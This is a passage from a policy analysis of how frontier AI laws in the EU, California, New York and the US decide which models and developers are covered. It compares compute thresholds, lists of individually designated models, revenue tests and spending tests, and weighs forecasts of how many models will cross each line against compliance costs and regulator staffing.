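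That may or may not have been a breach. AIAL reasons that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI might not need a second summary unless Sol is different enough to count as a separate model. Under the Commission's life-cycle rule, the two would similarly count as one model only if they share a pre-training run. AIAL could not establish whether they do, and plans to treat such models as separate in future. It also found that Google publishes one summary for a whole model family, even where the models differ significantly, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries that often reveal important differences between related models.

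When an authority designates models individually, whether it names a version or a whole family affects which models the law misses. Suppose a company makes four smaller models from one large model by distillation, pruning and fine-tuning. The large model is dangerous, and so is one of the small ones, which the company fine-tuned on biological data. If the authority names only the large model, it misses the dangerous small one. If it names the whole family, it covers both dangerous models but also three harmless ones. The code's rule on similar models could reduce the duties for those three, but not for the dangerous small model, which would score too high on the relevant tests.

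Naming a family also saves time. In the earlier example, the EU needed 25 weeks to designate Model C, even without an alert from its scientific panel. A company that released a new version every two months would have released two more by then. Under the Commission's life-cycle rule, though, the designation should carry over to the developer's later versions of Model C. The designation would not cover a successor with its own pre-training run, and other companies' modifications would usually fall below the one-third threshold.

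Added compute is the better test for a category, because thousands of developers who modify models can apply it themselves without running evaluations. Comparing behaviour suits an authority that designates models individually, because it has already examined one model and needs to know whether its decision still fits the next version. The authority could designate a model and everything derived from it, including models distilled from it, and then exempt any that testing showed to be harmless. It should define this family by how the developer made the models, since a company can change a brand name at any time.

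## Models wrongly covered and models missed

Compute thresholds and lists of named models both cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The number of harmless models a threshold covers can't exceed the total number of models above it, which researchers can count or forecast. Missed models are much harder to count because someone would have to test models that the law doesn't cover.

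### How many models will cross the lines

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly, as it did for the older threshold of 10^23 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, developers trained only two models above it in 2020 but released over 40 in 2023. By May 2025, there were at least 324.

In 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed today's legal thresholds. They extrapolated the growth of training compute and the way developers divide it among models of different sizes. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81), both as 90 percent ranges.

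"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" also considers a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The number barely changes because the threshold rises with the largest runs, whereas more models cross a fixed threshold each year than the year before.

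Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. "Notable" models include those that were state of the art, highly cited or widely used. The projection first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. It then assumes that smaller runs will be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and counts the models above the threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

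| Scenario | Cost of the largest chip cluster by 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | Above 10^26 by 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

If the median number grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 118 at the start of 2029. Kumar and Manning's median for almost the same date is 81, but 118 is well inside their range, so the two forecasts are closer than they first appear.

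Epoch AI counts one model per large training run, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model. This method fits the EU's life-cycle rule quite well, but it understates the number of reports due in California, where each substantially modified version needs a new report.

### The count so far

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025. Another 22 models are probably below that level, but the evidence is too thin to rule them out. Only two entries have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude figure is speculative, and the American threshold of 10^26 falls in the middle of its likely range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

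Bommasani and colleagues left open how many models are close to a threshold. On this list, 25 models have a numerical estimate, and nine of those are below 2 × 10^25. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, several of the nine could actually be on the other side of the EU threshold.

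Epoch AI's forecast of 30 models above 10^26 is for a few weeks from now, and there are reasons to think the true number is lower. The median scenario assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18 percent a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released fewer in 2025 than in 2024. Part of that fall may be due to a delay in recording new models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from larger pre-training runs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are also below 10^26, according to its own figures. But OpenAI's pre-training has improved rapidly since early 2026, so any slowdown may be over.

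Outsiders will find it harder to settle such questions because the developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, according to Stanford HAI. The usual formula for training compute uses those two numbers. Developers have to notify the Commission, so its list of systemic-risk models, which is still unpublished, could be based on better data.

### Why a high count doesn't prove over-inclusion

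Crossing a compute threshold shows that a model used a lot of computation, but not that it is dangerous. Suppose that 81 models exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, which is Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The number wrongly covered could be anywhere from zero, if all of them could help someone build a biological weapon, to 81, if none could.

Maldonado objects that lawmakers set the threshold to cover a handful of models, but it will end up covering a couple of hundred. Whether that is too many depends on the law's purpose. Under the EU act's relative definition, a model far behind the frontier doesn't belong in the upper tier, even if it is still dangerous. California's law targets catastrophic risk, and a model can cause a catastrophe just as easily after better models appear.

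Test results would be the best evidence that a threshold covers too many models. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold if evaluations of covered models kept finding very little risk. They believe the EU threshold already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, but give no test results to support this. Epoch AI's list makes their view plausible, since it includes the original GPT-4 from 2023. It also includes three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which can't write software exploits. They might still be used for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four risks in the EU code.

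### How capability rises below a compute threshold

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. One is that models below the threshold remain non-dangerous. That condition fails if a developer can get a dangerous ability with less computation than the law assumes.

Better algorithms are the most general cause of this. If they halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, the rate cited earlier, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Erben and colleagues warn that this progress is hard to measure at the frontier, because the necessary experiments are too expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A regulator who adjusted the threshold by the average rate could therefore set it much too high or too low in any particular year.

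Prices are easier to observe. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that puts the yearly fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark but only about 3-fold on another.

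These are the costs of running a model, so they don't show how much training compute has fallen. Suppose one model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, while another has 40 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion. Both take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the smaller one needs a tenth as much computation for each token it produces. If the two were equally capable, switching to the smaller one would cut running costs about tenfold without changing the training compute. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices. The fall in costs does show that an ability becomes affordable to many more people soon after it first appears, which makes missing a model more serious.

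Developers can also stay under a threshold by distilling a stronger model. As the example in the previous section showed, the student's total excludes most of the compute used to train the teacher. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research on other methods, such as reusing parts of existing models or expanding a small trained model into a larger one.

Small open models give a rough idea of how soon frontier abilities appear in models below the compute thresholds. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several general benchmarks. Training such a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold and less than 3 percent of the American one. Its developer would have to train it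 on more than 550 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

General benchmarks may not track dangerous abilities, but open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are also close behind closed models in cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports an October 2026 finding that they trail by six to seven months. The strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It may exceed the EU threshold, so the finding is better evidence of how fast cyber abilities spread than of how many models the law misses.

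Some capability comes from computation spent while a model is in use, which training thresholds don't count. The simplest method is to attempt a task many times. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Ansari suggests that methods like this could let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do something that would otherwise take 10^26, but these numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Software that gives a model tools and lasting memory can also make it more capable.

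Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker can quickly check whether a software exploit works, whereas checking a design for a biological weapon would take laboratory work. A training threshold is therefore likely to miss more cyber risk than biological risk.

None of this evidence shows how many models are missed. A regulator could estimate the number by testing a random sample of models below the threshold, perhaps using the inexpensive benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, then running specialist tests on a few of those models.

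### Models that a list has not reached yet

An authority that designates models individually can ignore training compute, but it misses every dangerous model until the designation is made. On average, the number missed at any time is the rate at which dangerous models appear multiplied by the time it takes to designate one. If one appears each month and designation takes 25 weeks, as in the faster version of the Model C example, an average of about six will be in use without the extra duties. If designation took three days, as the Commerce Department's action against Fable did, the average would be about 0.1. With a fixed delay, the list misses more models as dangerous models appear more often, even if the authority never misjudges one.

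The delay matters less for a model above the EU's compute threshold, because the duties already apply to its developer. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate such a model even if the developer never sent a notification.

A law could also list the exempt models instead of the covered ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a precedent in the Toxic Substances Control Act. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the country, and any chemical missing from the list counts as new and needs a licence. A similar AI law would cover a new model until the regulator understood it well enough to list it. Delays in updating the list would then leave too many models covered rather than too few. But thousands of weak models would also be missing from the list at first, so the law would still need a filter, such as a compute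 threshold, to exclude them.

### Why one line can err in both directions

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in 2026, in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and lawmakers set their threshold there. If the compute needed for that ability halves every nine months, about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is enough in 2028. An efficient company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that year has a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover. The law does cover a video generator trained that year with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even though it lacks the ability. Lowering the threshold to cover the efficient company's model would also cover more harmless ones, and raising it to exempt the video generator would also exempt more dangerous models.

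A lower threshold would also cover old models. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 used less efficient methods, so it would probably lack the ability that a model with the same training compute has in 2028. Erben and colleagues mention that a lower line might need an extra condition on when the developer built the model. One way to write such a rule would be:

threshold = 10^26 × 2^(−months since the starting date / 9)

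Each model would keep the threshold that applied when it was trained. The rule would then follow the average improvement in algorithms without covering old models, but it would still miss developers with better-than-average methods.

A regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise the threshold, despite the efficiency argument for lowering it. Erben and colleagues point out that even a small reduction could add many models, each of which might take considerable expertise to assess. They also note that an ability may become less dangerous as society adapts, for example by using other AI models to defend against it.

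The table shows how fast these aims diverge from a starting point of 10^26 FLOP if the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months and the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year.

| Aim | Threshold now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep covering the same ability | 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Keep the same distance from the largest run | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

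After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 130, so a regulator that can set only one must give up one of the aims.

While amending SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, California's legislature moved from guarding against missing models to guarding against wrongly covering them. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have caught later, more efficient models. The final version replaced the performance clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* notes that computing has historically become much cheaper over time, so a growing number of models above 10^26 operations would have escaped the law.

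### Ways to move the line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The two recommendations didn't match when the study came out in 2025. The table applies different rules to the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have numerical estimates.

| Rule | Approximate threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Current EU line | 1.0 × 10^25 | 25 |
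| Top 20 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Top 10 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2 |

A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only ten models, even if all eight without estimates were above it. On Epoch AI's median projection, it would cover about 30 by January 2027, so it would go from covering too few models to too many in about 18 months.

Erben and colleagues see several problems with indexing the threshold to the largest known training run, which would adjust it automatically. Developers couldn't plan for the changes, leading companies might time their disclosures to move the threshold, and it wouldn't respond to better algorithms. It could also move abruptly. Until Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been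 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 and removed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B from the upper tier, even though none of them had changed. Erben and colleagues suggest that following the trend across several frontier models would be more robust.

A law could instead cover a fixed number of models. Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This would make the regulator's workload more predictable than a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, which would cover 56 models in 2030 in the aggressive scenario. But a developer would have to know its rivals' training compute to know whether its own model was covered. Epoch AI treats its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30, so the regulator would probably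 have to tell each developer whether its model was covered.

The study also proposes that the regulator review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Because the largest training runs roughly double in size in six months, the regulator would have to allow for that growth when setting each threshold. Erben and colleagues also want regulators to publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that a change doesn't surprise a developer halfway through a training run.

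The study's summary recommends reviewing the threshold twice a year, but a later chapter leans towards a permanent expert body that assesses it continuously. A permanent body could respond faster to a breakthrough but would give developers less certainty. The study allows for combining the approaches, for instance by adding an emergency procedure to a regular schedule.

Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort. They expect abilities to spread to models trained with less compute, and would rather deal with those models through other powers, such as individual designation. This approach is sensible, but it depends on a procedure that the Commission has not yet used.

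To change the threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a measure that amends details of the law without a full legislative process. The Parliament and the Council then have three to six months to object, the same as for the designation criteria. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the compute used in the largest runs would grow by almost half in three months and more than double in six. Changes from a six-monthly review would therefore be difficult to put into effect on time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the law contains no formula for automatic updates. The Commission can also supplement the law's benchmarks and indicators, which might allow it to give test scores a larger role.

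California's law requires only an annual reassessment. The state department responsible can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to enact it, so the threshold could stay at 10^26 for years even if the department recommended a change every time. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the figure itself from 2027. The federal FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

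Maldonado argued in August 2026 that lawmakers should stop relying on a compute figure. She sees no strong technical basis for 10^26 FLOP, which the Biden administration chose before any model on the market had reached it. *Legal Considerations* partly defends the threshold. The most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a model above 10^26 would have been a significant step beyond what was known. That was a reasonable basis for an early warning, but it weakened once regulators and researchers had experience with models of that size.

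Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to develop a definition with advice from the private sector and update it regularly. The definition would describe capabilities relevant to the risks that the law addresses. This could reduce both errors, by covering an efficient but dangerous model and leaving out a large but harmless one. She also hopes that a federal definition would keep frontier laws from diverging further.

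She cites the EU's definition as an example of the idea, but that definition compares models with the frontier, so a model can drop out of it while still dangerous. Congress would have to tell CAISI whether to measure danger or distance from the frontier. CAISI would also need new tests as models saturate existing benchmarks, which would be difficult on its small budget.

### How much discretion an agency needs

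American export controls on supercomputers show why an agency may need to change its metric as well as its threshold. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. The metric eventually became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* says the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

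US agencies can usually update a definition faster than Congress can, but they still have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and issue a final rule. This can take from several months to several years, and White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules. If a new threshold took 18 months and algorithms kept improving at the assumed rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to a quarter of its original level in that time.

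An agency can skip some steps when it has good cause. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute or give the agency a deadline. Going faster gives the public and outside experts less chance to point out mistakes.

Courts may also reject an agency's definition. Until 2024, a doctrine called Chevron deference required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with an earlier case about the term "small electric motors". The Energy Department had decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued because they considered motors above 1 horsepower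 too powerful to count. In 2011, a court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was better.

A developer could bring a similar case if Congress regulated "frontier models" and an agency chose the compute threshold without clear authority to do so. Congress can largely prevent this by explicitly authorising the agency to define the term and update its definition. An agency authorised only to set the amount of training compute might not be able to switch to capability tests or count the compute used to run a model. Very broad authority is also legally risky, because the Supreme Court has become more sceptical of laws that leave major policy decisions to agencies. *Legal Considerations* describes a common compromise, in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency maintains a more detailed one. For frontier models,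 Congress could specify the dangers that concern it and expressly let the agency change both the threshold and the metric.

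## Compliance burden and how it is weighed against errors

A broader reporting rule misses fewer dangerous models, but it makes more developers pay for reports and tests and gives officials more to read. Governments have published some estimates of these costs, but most are rough.

### What reporting costs a developer

The US Commerce Department estimated that the reporting rule it proposed in 2024, but never finalised, would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds at the time. With 15 companies, the average would be about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year. The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to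 train, about 1,500 times that annual reporting cost.

The estimated hours would have covered several rounds of correspondence. Each quarter, a company would have told the department if it planned to train a model above 10^26 operations, or acquire a very large computing cluster, in the next six months. The department would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model files and red-teaming results. The company would have had 30 days to answer and seven more for any clarifications. A company with no further plans would still have had to confirm this for the next seven quarters. Under the rule, companies would have had to report test results but not run any tests, so the estimate leaves out evaluation. A developer that has signed the EU code must also evaluate its models, so its burden is probably much larger.

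The trade group CCIA (2024) thought quarterly reports would be too heavy a burden for companies and for the officials who would have to review them quickly. It wanted companies to report once or twice a year and have 60 days to answer questions. Yearly reports would have left a gap, because each report only had to cover the next six months. A training run that began seven months after one report could have finished before the next.

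ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the rule could burden open-source projects most, because they often have no single owner. It asked the Commerce Department to use performance thresholds instead of compute thresholds, a change that would have added testing costs.

Some of this work adds no cost because companies would do it anyway. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. For those companies, the law mainly adds deadlines, legal review and the risk of a fine. A new company without a safety framework would have to pay for all of the work.

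Delaying a release can cost a company much more than the staff time spent on compliance. If a new model would bring in $500 million a year more than the one it replaces, a 13-day delay, like the one before GPT-5.6's public release, would postpone about $18 million of that. The company would lose some of it permanently if customers went to a rival. Requiring companies to wait for officials can hold up a finished product, while requiring a report on the day of release causes little delay unless the report is late.

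### Costs per developer and costs per model

Some duties impose about the same burden however many models a company releases, while others recur with each model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes both kinds. A developer would maintain one safety framework and one security programme, certify its compliance every year, publish a risk report on all its models every six months and regularly engage an outside evaluator. It would also publish a system card for some new models.

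Suppose the company-wide duties cost $3 million a year and each system card costs $500,000. A company that released two models and wrote a card for each would pay $4 million, or $2 million per model. With ten models, it would pay $8 million, or $800,000 per model. Under Anthropic's proposal, a new model needs a card only if it is materially more capable than the company's earlier models in one of four dangerous areas, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. If only three of the ten needed cards, the total would be $4.5 million.

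New York's law also combines the two kinds of duty. Besides maintaining a framework, large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, so a company that frequently updates its models has a heavier reporting burden.

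Grouping related models can reduce the compliance work per model. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a government database in which developers could register a family of models, maintain entries only for the most capable one on each measurable dimension, and check those entries twice a year. If one of a company's ten models was best at general tasks and another at biology, the company would check two entries instead of ten. Grouping would be safe only if the registry measured the right dimensions. If it left out biology, the model best at biology would have no entry of its own.

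Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what companies spend on development. He reasoned that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Releases are now more frequent than that, with Anthropic releasing versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. Even if such versions share a training run, each can require new documents. Compliance still costs the largest companies a small fraction of their spending, since the $8 million in the example above is less than 1 percent of a $1 billion research budget.

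### What the regulator needs

California could spend millions of dollars a year administering SB 53 without testing any models. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) analysed a version of the bill that gave most of the work to the Justice Department. The department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff, and said it could not absorb the cost. Later amendments moved incident reports and risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which might need a few million dollars a year, according to the California Legislature. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands more to review the law's definitions, and the Justice Department would still have enforcement costs. If the total were $3 million a year and ten developers had the heavier duties, California would spend $300,000 a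 year per developer.

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new oversight office's costs. These payments protect the office from some budget cuts but add to the burden on developers.

In the EU, the harder problem is finding staff. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, it employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply described in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That figure is best compared with the safety unit's 40, because much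 of the office does other work. The safety unit isn't the only one that supervises these models, so the shortfall is probably less than fourfold. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains why the office has grown slowly. In autumn 2025, it advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and some took other jobs while waiting months for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute had no law to enforce but had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical. It can hire most nationalities for many technical jobs.

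The EU office also has duties beyond supervising models. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans to hire 53 people for such duties, including centralised enforcement of the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the office now also enforces rules on AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and on those built into the largest online platforms.

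The number of models the staff can review depends on how closely they examine each one. Suppose a thorough assessment takes four specialists six months, or two person-years. The 40 people in the safety unit could finish 20 assessments a year if they did nothing else, and 160 people could finish 80. If one person could check a short report in two weeks, 40 people could check about 1,000 a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. The office could read a short report on each, but would take years to assess them all thoroughly.

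A regulator can save time by relying on some developers more than others. Christoph notes that companies that signed the EU code can expect fewer requests for information than those that didn't. A regulator can also use outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, developers could pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Companies might still choose lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones. But few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and a law requiring many more evaluations would not immediately increase their number.

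### Sparing small companies

A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies most. If compliance costs $1 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends 10 percent.

The economists William Brock and David Evans showed in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985) that lighter rules for smaller businesses can be efficient, because some compliance and enforcement costs don't shrink with the size of the business. For example, inspecting a small factory can cost a regulator as much as inspecting a large one, but it usually prevents less pollution. But a business just below the cut-off may avoid growing.

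Developers have less reason to hold down their revenue than their training compute. The more serious problem is that the pollution argument relies on small factories usually emitting less, whereas a small AI company's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

California raised its revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million in September 2025. In its letter, Anthropic defended lighter treatment for smaller companies, arguing that they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. That supports having a threshold, but not choosing $500 million over $100 million.

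The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended. They argued that the law should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and quoted the warning by Bommasani and colleagues, including its example of DeepSeek. Their members include large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same duties. The objection is still correct, because a developer's revenue does not show what its model can do.

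However, the revenue threshold exempts few companies that are small in the ordinary sense. It matters only for developers that have already exceeded 10^26 operations, which takes a great deal of money, so it mainly exempts well-funded laboratories with few customers. A ten-person company with a dangerous biological model is exempt because of the compute threshold, and would remain exempt if California abolished the revenue threshold.

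Anthropic's proposed test covers well-funded laboratories because a developer can meet it by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even without $500 million in AI revenue. It counts only revenue from AI, which leaves out a large company in another industry that is experimenting with a model. The proposal sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities.

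### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that whether a frontier law applies to a company should depend on its AI spending rather than on its models. Ball also criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

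Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine, because its risks depend partly on how a company guards its secrets, vets its employees and uses its own models. Drug regulators can approve each product because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after the manufacturer ships it. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

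Assessing models one at a time can miss a danger that comes from using two together. For example, a company might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that knows about making them. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they might be. A law that covered only the agent might never lead anyone to examine the combination.

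A company-based law also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers could report on all their models at regular intervals, and between reports on any decision likely to add a major capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. The same rule would apply whether the decision created a new version or only connected an old one to new tools. Developers would still have to decide which capabilities were major, but a mistake would not exempt a company from the law.

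Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger because a company that owes expensive duties only after finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. The public depends on developers' own research into these dangers, so the law could reduce the evidence it was meant to produce. A spending test avoids this problem because the company has the same duties whatever it finds.

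The table applies the three size tests to invented companies. The state-law column shows which of them owe the heavier duties of a large developer.

| Company | State laws | Anthropic's test | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with $20 billion revenue, $20 million of it from AI; $200 million AI research; one model at 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| New laboratory with $10 million revenue; $2 billion AI research; one model at 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
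| Laboratory with $300 million revenue; $3 billion AI research; many models, all below 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Small company with $30 million revenue; $80 million AI research; a dangerous model at 5 × 10^24 | No | No | No |

None of the tests covers small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good way to regulate those developers. Strict controls on who may own or use a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need special supervision because their models would be the most advanced.

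They also expect a company to have trouble hiding its size by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious.

Their claim that a spending threshold would need less updating than a compute threshold is less certain. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest chip cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, so many companies far from the frontier might soon spend $1 billion a year. Their sample definition also depends on whether research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of reaching roughly human reasoning abilities, which lawyers could dispute as easily as what counts as training compute. A company-based trigger is still useful for a regulator with few staff, because it starts with a short list of companies that have the money to comply.

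### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

Lawyers and economists have long studied a similar choice in other areas of law. A law can set a speed limit of 60, or it can prohibit driving unreasonably fast and let a court decide what that means. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner asked how precise a law should be. When rules are precise, people know what they may do, and disputes are cheaper to settle. But precise rules cost more to write, go out of date sooner, and prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. Ehrlich and Posner concluded that lawmakers should choose the level of precision that minimizes the sum of these costs.

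Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), drew the distinction by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Writing a rule takes more work at the start, but each later case is cheaper. If the extra work of writing it costs C, and deciding a case costs r under the rule and s under the standard, the rule is cheaper over n cases when:

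n × (s − r) > C

Suppose a regulator spends 300 units developing a published test that costs 1 unit to apply to each model, while judging a model case by case costs 5. The test saves 4 units per model, so it recovers its development cost after 75 models. If the regulator has to replace the test every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, it would have to test 75 models in each six-month period to break even. Kumar and Manning expect only about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. With so few models, case-by-case judgement could be cheaper, although a rule that needs little updating, such as a compute figure, would cost much less to develop.

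Kaplow also pointed out that a rule need not be simple. A crude rule makes mistakes because it uses too little information, but lawmakers often compare it with a detailed standard and blame the mistakes on its being fixed in advance. A formula based on six benchmarks is as much a rule as a compute threshold, but it uses more information about each model. The EU's seven designation criteria work as a standard because developers learn how the Commission weighs them only when it decides.

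Uncertainty also adds to developers' expenses, because under a standard they may have to hire lawyers or take unnecessary precautions. A secret threshold can be as expensive to write as a published rule and still leave developers uncertain.

### Adding up the costs

The total cost of a reporting law has three parts:

total cost = burden on covered models + harm from missed models + cost of deciding which models to cover

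In a hypothetical example, ten of 100 models are dangerous. A full evaluation costs 20 units and a light report costs 1. Each dangerous model causes harm worth H units on average unless it receives a full evaluation.

- A broad category requires full evaluations of 40 models, including all the dangerous ones.
- An authority that compiles a list screens 20 models at 5 units each and orders full evaluations of eight. It misses three dangerous models.
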